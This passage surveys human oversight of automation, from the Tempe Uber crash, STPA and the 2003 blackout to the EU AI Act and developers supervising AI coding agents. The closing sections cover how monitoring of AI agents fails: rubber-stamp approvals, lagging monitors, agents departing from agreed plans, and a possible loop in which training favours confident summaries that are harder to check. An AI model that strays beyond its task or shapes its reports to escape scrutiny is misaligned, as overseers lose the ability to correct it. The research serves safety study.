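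| 0.2 seconds | The car began to slow and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, or 19 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 55 metres to stop from that speed. The sensors first detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away, but she was less than 20 metres away when Vasquez looked up.

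Vasquez had been looking down at her phone, which was playing a television programme. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for failing to guard against complacency. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, had recently cut the test crew from two people to one, and rarely checked its recordings of the drivers.

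A second person might have seen Herzberg, but Skitka's findings on crews are a reason not to count on that. The emergency braking would have been a more dependable backup. It also has a machine monitor a person, the arrangement Fitts and colleagues preferred in 1951.

### How long drivers need

Some automated cars let the driver stop watching the road and signal the driver to take over when the automation reaches its limits. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of these takeovers and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond. Averages in individual studies ranged from under one second to almost 20.

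How long drivers take to resume control from an automated car depends on how urgent the request is. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let 26 drivers take over at their own pace in a simulator, the average was 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if the driver had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, in which a car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers about 800 metres. A carmaker that allowed only the average time would leave many drivers without enough.

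Drivers can also take back the controls before they are ready to drive. In 2014 Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. Christian Gold and colleagues found that drivers given five seconds' warning instead of seven reacted sooner but checked their surroundings less and braked more. They reacted sooner mainly because they did less to understand the traffic.

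Nearly all of these experiments begin with a warning, but the driver in Tempe got no useful warning. When a car makes a mistake without alerting the driver, the driver first has to notice the problem, and takeover times don't measure how long that takes.

### Watching the driver

Most automated driving on public roads is partial, meaning that the car steers and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to supervise it continuously. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that studies disagree on whether partial automation reduces the driver's workload. Some studies have found that drivers look away from the road much more when using it. In simulators, drivers can become more aware of their surroundings if they use the spare time to watch traffic, but less aware if they use it for something else.

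Drivers' opinions are just as mixed. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46 percent thought Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 percent reported becoming more complacent. The same driver could experience both at different times.

Carmakers first checked drivers' attention by sensing their hands on the wheel, but a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. Newer systems use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. In 2024 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems and found 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Since July 2026, all new cars sold in the European Union have had to warn drivers who are visibly distracted.

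Warnings change drivers' behaviour, but drivers also adapt to them. In another 2024 study by the Institute, 14 people drove Teslas about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings. As they got used to the warnings, they learned to respond before one escalated, and they did more things unrelated to driving around the time of the warnings.

Drivers may fail to prevent a crash even when they are looking at the road. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to respond to a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of the 76 crashed while looking at the object. Several had expected the car to avoid it. A camera that detects where a driver is looking cannot detect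 whether the driver realises that the car will hit an obstacle.

### Keeping people involved

One remedy is to hand a task back to the person from time to time, an approach known as adaptive automation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues examined it in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* as a way to keep the benefits of automation with fewer of its drawbacks. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy reported that ten minutes of manual monitoring in the middle of a session helped people catch more automation failures afterwards. The effect is promising, but the experiments lasted only hours. Timing also matters, because switching automation on or off takes extra work, and an operator who is already busy may have no attention to spare.

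Another remedy is to show people when the machine is uncertain. In a simulator study by Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013), people supervised an automated car in snow. Those who could see an estimate of the car's ability to drive itself took over sooner when needed. They also spent less time looking at the road, which is sensible only if the display is accurate. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) found that pilots made better use of an aid for handling ice on the aircraft when it showed a continually updated level of confidence in its diagnosis.

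Such a display improves what Lee and See called resolution. It would not have helped much in Tempe unless the software's repeated reclassifications of Herzberg had counted as uncertainty and triggered an immediate warning. The display gives no warning when a system reports high confidence but is wrong, so designers have to test whether reported confidence drops in the situations where the system fails.

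Operators can also benefit from seeing what the automation is doing even when its confidence level is high. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes tests, in a full-scale nuclear simulator, of displays that directly showed the automation's responsibilities and activities. Such displays suit a control room, where people have much more time to study a screen than a driver does.

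Training can include failures, too. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found in 2008 that people who had experienced an aid's mistakes during training checked it more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could make them. Some still followed wrong advice later. The planted errors that Gan and Gan proposed for testing skill could serve the same purpose during ordinary work, if employers can use them safely. A pharmacy could give a pharmacist a wrong dose to check and remove it if the pharmacist missed the error, but a carmaker cannot safely plant errors on a motorway.

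In 2013 Google filmed employees who were trying out a car that drove itself on motorways but relied on them to take over when necessary. John Krafcik, who later ran its self-driving business, told reporters that some had put on make-up, used their phones or fallen asleep. The company stopped developing the feature and concentrated instead on cars that would never require a passenger to take over.

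## Safety as a control problem for organisations and networks, 1997 onward

Before the crash in Tempe, Uber's managers had removed two safeguards that might have made up for Vasquez's distraction. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer, thought that major accidents usually develop this way. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he treated safety as a control problem at every level from the government down to whoever handles the hazard.

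### The drift towards the edge

Rasmussen drew the system as a stack of levels: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff and the work itself. Laws, policies and plans pass down the stack, and incident reports and work records pass back up. Each pair of levels forms a control loop, but the loops run at very different speeds. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write a detailed safety rule, and by then a company might have replaced the equipment it covered.

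People have some freedom in how they do their jobs. No set of instructions covers everything, which is why civil servants can strike by working strictly to the rules. People try small variations and keep the ones that work. Managers reward variations that save money, and workers prefer those that save effort. Both pressures move work towards the limit of what is safe without anyone intending it.

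Safeguards can hide this drift. Suppose a ferry's crew forgets to close the bow doors on 1 sailing in 1,000, and three independent checks each miss the mistake 1 time in 10. With 5,000 sailings a year, the results are:

| Checks still in use | How often the ferry sails with its doors open |
|---|---|
| 3 | Once in 200 years |
| 2 | Once in 20 years |
| 1 | Once in 2 years |
| None | 5 times a year |

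A crew that drops the first check makes the ferry ten times as dangerous but will probably see no difference for years. Engineers at NASA, by contrast, saw the damaged O-rings and explained them away.

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions by people in several departments and companies. Added equipment and overloaded trucks had made the ship less stable, the berth did not suit it, and managers were pressing the crew to save time. Each person was trying to keep costs down in their own job, and none could see how the decisions combined.

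Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins or safety campaigns would have a lasting effect. A wider margin may not last, because people adapt to it and use it up. A campaign counters the pressure to save money and effort only while it continues. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise near it. After Three Mile Island, reactor operators got an instrument that shows how close the cooling water is to boiling, which makes the limit visible for one hazard.

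An instrument that shows how close work is to the limit of safe operation is much harder to build for a whole company, because one department's distance from the limit depends on what the others are doing. Rasmussen's diagram also has no scale. An investigator can say after any accident that the organisation had drifted towards the limit, so the idea is most useful when somebody measures the drift beforehand, for example by counting skipped checks each month.

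### Leveson's method

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the view of safety as a control problem to develop a procedure for finding hazards. Older procedures focus on parts that fail. To build a fault tree, analysts start from an accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each part and work out what happens if it fails.

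Both can miss accidents in which every part works. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that unfolds its legs as it comes in to land. The legs vibrate, the sensors register this as a touchdown, and the computer shuts off the thrusters in mid-air. Investigators think this is probably how NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999.

Leveson's procedure is called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. As Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook*, it has four steps:

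1. **Name the losses** that nobody will accept, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to them.
2. **Draw who controls what**, with an arrow down for each command and an arrow up for the feedback on it.
3. **List the commands and ask how each could be unsafe.** There are four ways: the controller does not give it when it is needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late.
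4. **Trace the causes.** Ask what the controller would have to believe to act that way, and what feedback could create that belief. Then ask how the system could fail to carry out a correct command.

The lander's computer gave an unsafe command to shut off the thrusters in the air because it treated vibration in the legs as a sign that the craft had landed. At the fourth step, an engineer can add a rule that the computer must ignore the leg sensors until the craft is close to the ground.

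### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada lost power. The failure began in Ohio, in the area of a utility called FirstEnergy:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The program that produces FirstEnergy's control room alarms stalls |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator has no record of it and dismisses the report |
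| 14:54 | The backup computer fails as well, because the stalled program moved to it intact |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The second and third lines do the same |
| 15:46 | The operators have begun to realise that the grid is in danger |
| 16:06 | Another major line disconnects, and the failure spreads beyond Ohio |

A US-Canadian task force concluded that the blackout was largely preventable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Leveson's steps help to explain why it still happened.

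The loss was the blackout, and the hazard was a grid in which one more failure would overload the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's grid entered that state at 15:05. Industry rules required operators to correct it within 30 minutes, but the next line failed after 27.

The diagram of who controls what has FirstEnergy's operators at its centre. Above them was a regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator, which could warn them of trouble. Beside them were computer staff, who looked after the equipment that gave the operators their feedback. The operators' most important command that afternoon would have been to cut off enough customers around Cleveland and Akron to relieve the lines:

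| How the command could be unsafe | Result |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The remaining lines overload, which is what happened |
| Given when not needed | Customers lose power for nothing |
| Given too late | By 15:46 even a very large cut might not have helped |
| Stopped too soon | The lines overload again |

The operators did not give the command because they thought the grid was fine. They had heard no alarms, and FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to warn them that the others had failed. The computer staff received automatic messages about the failed computers and restarted one at 15:08. They saw that its programs were running but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working. At the regional coordinator, an analyst had fixed an error in a monitoring program but forgot to turn its automatic checks back on before going to lunch.

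The diagram clearly shows the missing link between the computer staff and the operators. One cheap remedy is a test alarm that sounds every minute, so that operators know there is a fault if it stops. They would then have known about the problem about 50 minutes before the first of the three lines failed.

The levels above the control room matter too. The trees had been growing towards the lines for years, and FirstEnergy's twice-yearly inspection flights were a poor way to judge the gap. None of the three lines was carrying more than its rated load, and the first was at 44 percent. NERC set the industry's rules, which were voluntary. Its report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) states that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose" and holds the people responsible for trimming the tree accountable. The task force made 46 recommendations, and the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio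 Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that the first was to make the rules mandatory. Congress provided for mandatory rules in 2005.

Such tables are easy to fill in once the accident has happened. An analyst working in 2002 would probably have listed "operators do not know the alarms have failed", since the fourth step covers missing feedback for every command. But the analyst would also have listed hundreds of other possibilities, and FirstEnergy would have had to choose which ones to spend money on.

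### Comparisons with older methods

Japan's space agency tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft that engineers had already examined with a fault tree. According to Kim, STPA found every hazard in the fault tree, plus others from software errors, design flaws and interactions between parts.

In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner ran a controlled experiment in which 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of safety requirements for the software but took beginners longer. In 2019 Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system and found that the two gave similar results.

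STPA seems to find somewhat more hazards where software makes the decisions, but it takes more work. The size of the advantage is uncertain, partly because analysts can count one hazard as three by describing it in more detail. The comparisons measure what analysts wrote down, and none shows that systems designed with STPA have fewer accidents. Showing that would require studying many similar systems over many years.

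The method depends heavily on the person using it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposed a more formal version of the last step because newcomers got stuck there.

### Resilience engineering

Analysts use STPA to find ways that control could fail. In 2006 Leveson, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods edited *Resilience Engineering*, which helped to found a field concerned with how people keep control when conditions change. Hollnagel later argued that if an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators who study only the failure ignore 9,999 successes. People constantly adjust their work to cope with shortages and surprises, and the same kinds of adjustment produce both the successes and the occasional failure. The Durham miners made such an adjustment when they spread a delay over two or three shifts, and it would not have appeared in any accident report.

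Hollnagel lists four abilities that a resilient organisation needs. FirstEnergy was short of all of them:

| Ability | What it means | FirstEnergy in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Know what to do when something happens | Investigators found no plan for the sudden loss of the area's nuclear plant |
| Monitor | Watch for what could soon matter | Nobody noticed for more than an hour that the alarms had stopped |
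| Learn | Change after experience | The alarm program had failed before, but still nothing warned of a failure |
| Anticipate | Think ahead to new threats | Staff did not routinely calculate what the next failure would do |

Critics object that resilience is hard to measure. If an organisation is called resilient because it survived a crisis, the word can become another name for the outcome. Hollnagel devised a questionnaire in which staff rate their organisation on each ability, but the research on situation awareness found that people are poor judges of what they have missed. Performance on ordinary days may also reveal little about how an organisation will handle rare events. For example, FirstEnergy's control room worked well enough on most days before the 2003 blackout.

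In 2020 Leveson argued that Hollnagel had caricatured traditional safety engineering as waiting for accidents and then investigating them, when engineers in aviation and defence had spent decades designing out hazards before accidents happened.

Defenders can reply that accident counts are no better as a measure where accidents are rare, since ten years without one may be luck. Parts of resilience can also be measured directly. A company could give several control rooms the same unrehearsed fault in a simulator, time how long each takes to recover, and check whether those that scored higher on the questionnaire recover faster. Without results like that, Hollnagel's list is a sensible set of questions to ask, but a score based on it is not good evidence of resilience.

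### The Flash Crash

FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour between the first line failure and the wider collapse. In financial markets, where computers do much of the trading, people can lose control in minutes, a problem Wiener had predicted with fast machines.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 index of American shares. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the regulators' report on the result.

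The rule was meant to keep the program from selling faster than the market could absorb, but volume can rise without any increase in demand. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth and the volume triples, it sells 5,400, though nobody new wants to buy. This is roughly what happened. In one 14-second period, fast automated traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

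The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of that morning's level. Share prices also fell, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those a few minutes earlier. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 p.m.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in the contract and found that the fastest traders had not changed their behaviour when prices fell. The traders who normally bridge the gap between buyers and sellers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, or 8 percent of what the fund wanted to sell. The market could therefore run out of buyers without any computer breaking down. It is less certain how much of the fall was due to the fund. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund's orders never directly took the prices on offer, while other researchers found that about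 half of them did.

### Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, lost control of its own trading. A technician installing new software that July had missed one of the eight computers that sent the company's orders to the exchanges, and nobody had checked the work.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that machine still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the counter that signalled to this function that an order was complete, and they had not retested the function. The new software reused the setting that had once switched the old function on.

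When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth computer began filling customers' orders but could not detect when they were complete, so it kept trading. It turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had warning of the problem and the authority to act on it. A Knight system had sent 97 emails mentioning the old function, starting an hour and a half before the market opened, but they were not designed as alerts and staff did not usually read them. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but the screen did not show the account's limit, ran late when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. Nobody had written down when to disconnect a faulty system.

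So the technicians tried to repair the system while it was trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven computers where it was working correctly, which switched on the old function there too and increased the losses. Like the second mate steering the *Crown Princess*, they misunderstood the fault and made it worse.

An automatic limit would have taken effect far sooner. The account was supposed to hold no more than $2 million in positions, but Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in under a second.

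A rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the company's controls and judged them adequate, but had not considered what would happen if its order-sending software malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

### What automatic halts can do

In the Flash Crash, an automatic halt stopped the fall in futures. The exchange's computers detected that the next trades would push the price beyond a set range, and they stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction. In testimony to the US Senate, Duffy (2010) said the price rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

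The five-second halt was too short for a person to work out what had gone wrong, but it helped by breaking the loop in which selling created volume, which led to more selling. It also gave buyers' orders time to arrive. In terms of the time condition, the halt increased the time until harm, but recovery still depended on the market.

A halt cannot create buyers or establish the right price. After the pause, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but there were still far fewer orders than before, according to FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*. The pause also covered only one market, and some individual shares kept falling. In June 2010, a month after the crash, American exchanges began introducing five-minute pauses for individual shares. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that official advisers later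 judged that the five-second pause in futures had worked well but might be too short after major news.

Trading halts can speed up a fall in prices if traders rush to sell before a halt begins. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On the rule's fourth day, prices reached the second limit within about two minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. The authorities dropped the rule that night. Prices were already falling for other reasons, so the halts may not have caused the rush, but with the second limit so close to the first, traders had a strong reason to sell quickly.

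A halt based on price would also have missed most of Knight's mistake. Knight's orders dominated trading and moved the price by more than 10 percent in only 37 of the 154 stocks. A limit inside the company could have caught the error in all 154, because it would have measured Knight's own position.

Power grids have automatic protection too, and it can fail in a disturbance its designers did not expect. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power. In October, a European expert panel reported that power had begun to swing back and forth across the grid in the half hour before the blackout, and that operators had calmed the swings with measures that also raised the voltage. Generators then disconnected because the voltage was too high, their disconnection raised it further, and the grid collapsed in less than 30 seconds. Automatic equipment cut off customers as designed. This is the right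 response when there is too little power, as in Ohio, but it tends to raise the voltage.

### Using the method on AI developers

AI companies now let AI agents write and change the companies' internal code. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used Leveson's method and two related ones to look for ways that people at such a company could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop those changes in time. They could not estimate probabilities, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened and there is no agreed way to break one down into steps.

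They began with the second step, mapping who controls what, using safety policies that AI companies had published. The policies covered monitoring, access and code review in much more detail than who was in charge of those safeguards. For four commands, including the power to pause or restrict an AI system, the policies named nobody to give them. They gave one role the power to extend a system's use before an audit, but named no role that could reduce it. Somebody inside a company may well have that job, but an outsider cannot tell, and in an emergency it matters a great deal whether the staff know who it is.

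Carlucci and colleagues also questioned the timing of the safeguards. If monitoring takes 30 minutes to flag a problem and an agent makes one change a minute, the agent will have made 30 more changes before anyone learns of the problem. A correct order to stop may still come too late, as it did at Knight.

They analysed a generic company constructed from public documents, and they acknowledge that other analysts would have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. A developer could repeat the analysis with its real procedures and then test the answers, for example by ordering an unannounced stop and timing it.

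Engineers have also begun to use AI to do the analysis itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies hazards that include reports being emailed with unresolved errors and results being steered by an altered description of the system. Rules against these hazards can make the tool's work easier to trace, but they do not show whether the tool finds the hazards that matter. Testing that would require experts to analyse the same system without seeing the tool's list.

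## People overseeing AI systems, 2016 onward

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gave people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them, such as the refusal of a loan. Where the regulation allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to review it. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission put human agency and oversight first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Human oversight, in which people monitor an automated system and can correct, override or stop it, has become a standard safeguard in AI law and company policy.

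*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a "human in the loop" in AI to several fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm. In debates about autonomous weapons, the human was there to authorise an attack. In machine learning, people labelled data or rated a model's answers so that engineers could train it further. Somebody who clicks "approve" for an AI system today may be preventing harm, authorising an action and providing training data at the same time.

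### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides the duty of oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the developer has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 26, the organisation using it has to choose the overseers, who need "the necessary competence, training and authority" as well as support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses.

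The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out what the overseers must be in a position to do. Earlier research and accidents give reasons to doubt most of it:

| What Article 14 expects of overseers | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally | Experienced Boeing 737 pilots could not explain some of its modes |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Telling students to verify every instruction did not reduce the events they missed |
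| Interpret the output correctly | Operators at Three Mile Island misread a rising water level |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions |
| Stop the system safely | Knight Capital's staff had no rule for when to disconnect theirs |

The Article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It is most specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match, although national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities. If each person accepted 1 false match in 5, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 1 in 25. But the system proposes false matches because the two faces look alike, so the same pair is likely to fool both people.

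None of these duties is binding yet. The rules were due to apply to most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Companies therefore still have no official standard defining effective oversight.

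The rule on automation bias may be especially hard to enforce. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts the duty mainly on developers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases the overseer has to finish in an hour.

### Whether people can do this job

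In 2022 Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee governments' algorithms. He objected that the policies depend on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which most of the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. He also thought oversight gives false reassurance, because an agency can point to the overseer to justify an algorithm it should never have used. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suited the decision and that the proposed oversight worked, and then to submit both claims to public review.

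His objection is strongest when somebody has to find rare errors in a long stream of mostly good decisions. It is weaker when a refused loan applicant appeals, because the applicant has already picked out the disputed case. The reviewer then has a reason to look closely and does not have to stay alert all day, but must still be competent.

In a paper she first circulated in 2016, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone" when the system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame for something they barely controlled, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples included Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

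The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe later raised the same problem. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Rafaela Vasquez, the driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. There was some basis for blaming Vasquez, because she was distracted, but Uber had removed safeguards that might have compensated for her distraction.

*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article that cites Elish's warning, still recommends keeping a person in charge. It concedes that human oversight does not always improve results, and that machines may be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses. But it argues that a person has to answer for the decision and weigh the system's advice against circumstances the system may not handle. Mitchell and colleagues add the practical concern that an AI system able to act by itself can do irreversible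 damage in ways nobody tested before its release.

These are good reasons to have an overseer, but they do not address Green's objection to counting the overseer as a safeguard without evidence. It is also unfair to hold people accountable for an outcome they had no time or information to change.

### The work of supervising AI agents

A program that screens job applicants produces a score, which a person can accept or reject. An AI agent carries out many steps on its own, such as reading files, running commands and changing code, to reach a goal described in ordinary language. Its supervisor may have to approve individual actions, follow the plan and review the result. Most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programmers, who adopted them early. Ordinary programming is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Act's human oversight requirement, Article 14, will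 not cover much of this work.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the three researchers. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed forbidden actions, agreed a plan with the agent and broke the job into small pieces.

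The developers rarely watched the agent at work, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. When something went wrong halfway, their attempts to correct the agent often failed, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. They did most of their checking after the agent had finished, and they had to check again after every correction because the agent might have changed other parts of the code as well.

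One developer still read and approved every line. Others relied on shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said that the lines "looked legit".

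The first shortcut is risky because agents do not always follow the plan. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), they could reinterpret it, change its criteria or take on more than the developer had asked for. But reading everything may be impossible. If an agent writes 2,000 lines in an hour and a careful reviewer reads 400, each hour of the agent's work takes five hours to review.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found the same pressure in a larger survey, of 203 developers who used agents. The researchers had discarded 380 other submissions. Sixty-nine percent of the developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Eighty-three percent said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

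Reviewing code and approving actions were separate habits. An agent can delete a database or read a password file without leaving a trace in the finished code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. That difference could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to look less closely when the agent asked for permission.

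Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Seventy percent of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. The survey relied on developers' own accounts and did not observe them at work.

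### What happens when people approve every action

Usage records avoid some of that weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people using its coding agent approved 97 percent of requests for permission. This rate alone does not show carelessness, because if 99 percent of the requests were harmless, a perfect supervisor would approve 99 percent of them.

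To find out whether people were really checking, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. They blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. An automatic check, itself an AI model, blocked 937, or 89 percent. The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

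| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, so the commands that the check missed were especially likely to get past the testers too.

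Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline in Mackworth's clock test, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions were safe. Even so, only a very large bias could explain a gap between 13.6 and 89 percent.

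In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual users and small teams. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to approve actions again. Bainbridge warned about this arrangement, in which a person gets the unusual cases after a long period of not following the work.

People may do better with fewer and larger decisions. Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. A rejection suggests that the user read the plan, even if they only wanted something different. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting through review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code.

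Experience also changes how people supervise. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. With experience, users seem to move from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong, which is supervisory control in Sheridan's sense.

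### Whether overseeing weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has several links, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who leave work to AI lose skills or never learn them | Direct but limited, from the Polish colonoscopy study and the experiment with programmers learning a new code library |
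| People who answer many requests stop examining them | Fairly direct, from Anthropic's test |
| Supervisors lose track of what the agent is doing | Developers' own accounts, and experiments with older automation |
| Careless approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | None so far |

The last link would create a feedback loop. Developers train models on people's ratings and often judge agents by whether users accept their work. A tired overseer may approve a confident summary that is easy to skim and reject a longer one that admits doubts. If approval counts as success, training will favour the confident summary, even if nobody intends it to, and the next overseer will have less information for judging the work. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and their evidence for it is indirect, such as findings that people prefer and trust models that agree with them. A direct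 test would be to train two copies of an agent, one on approvals from rested reviewers and one on approvals from tired reviewers, and compare how easily fresh reviewers could find the errors in each copy's work.

The slogan also combines two causes, lack of practice and careless approval, that need different remedies. Developers who no longer write code get out of practice even if they review every line with care, so better review screens would not help. Those who write code every morning may still approve requests all afternoon without checking them, which more practice would not prevent.

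Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to make up for lost practice. They suggest keeping overseers attentive with breaks, rotation between tasks, and requiring approval only for decisions that need human judgement. Overseers could also write down their own view before seeing the agent's, so that its answer does not influence theirs. Employers could plant known errors to check whether overseers still catch them. They should not let the person who benefits from the agent's output approve it.

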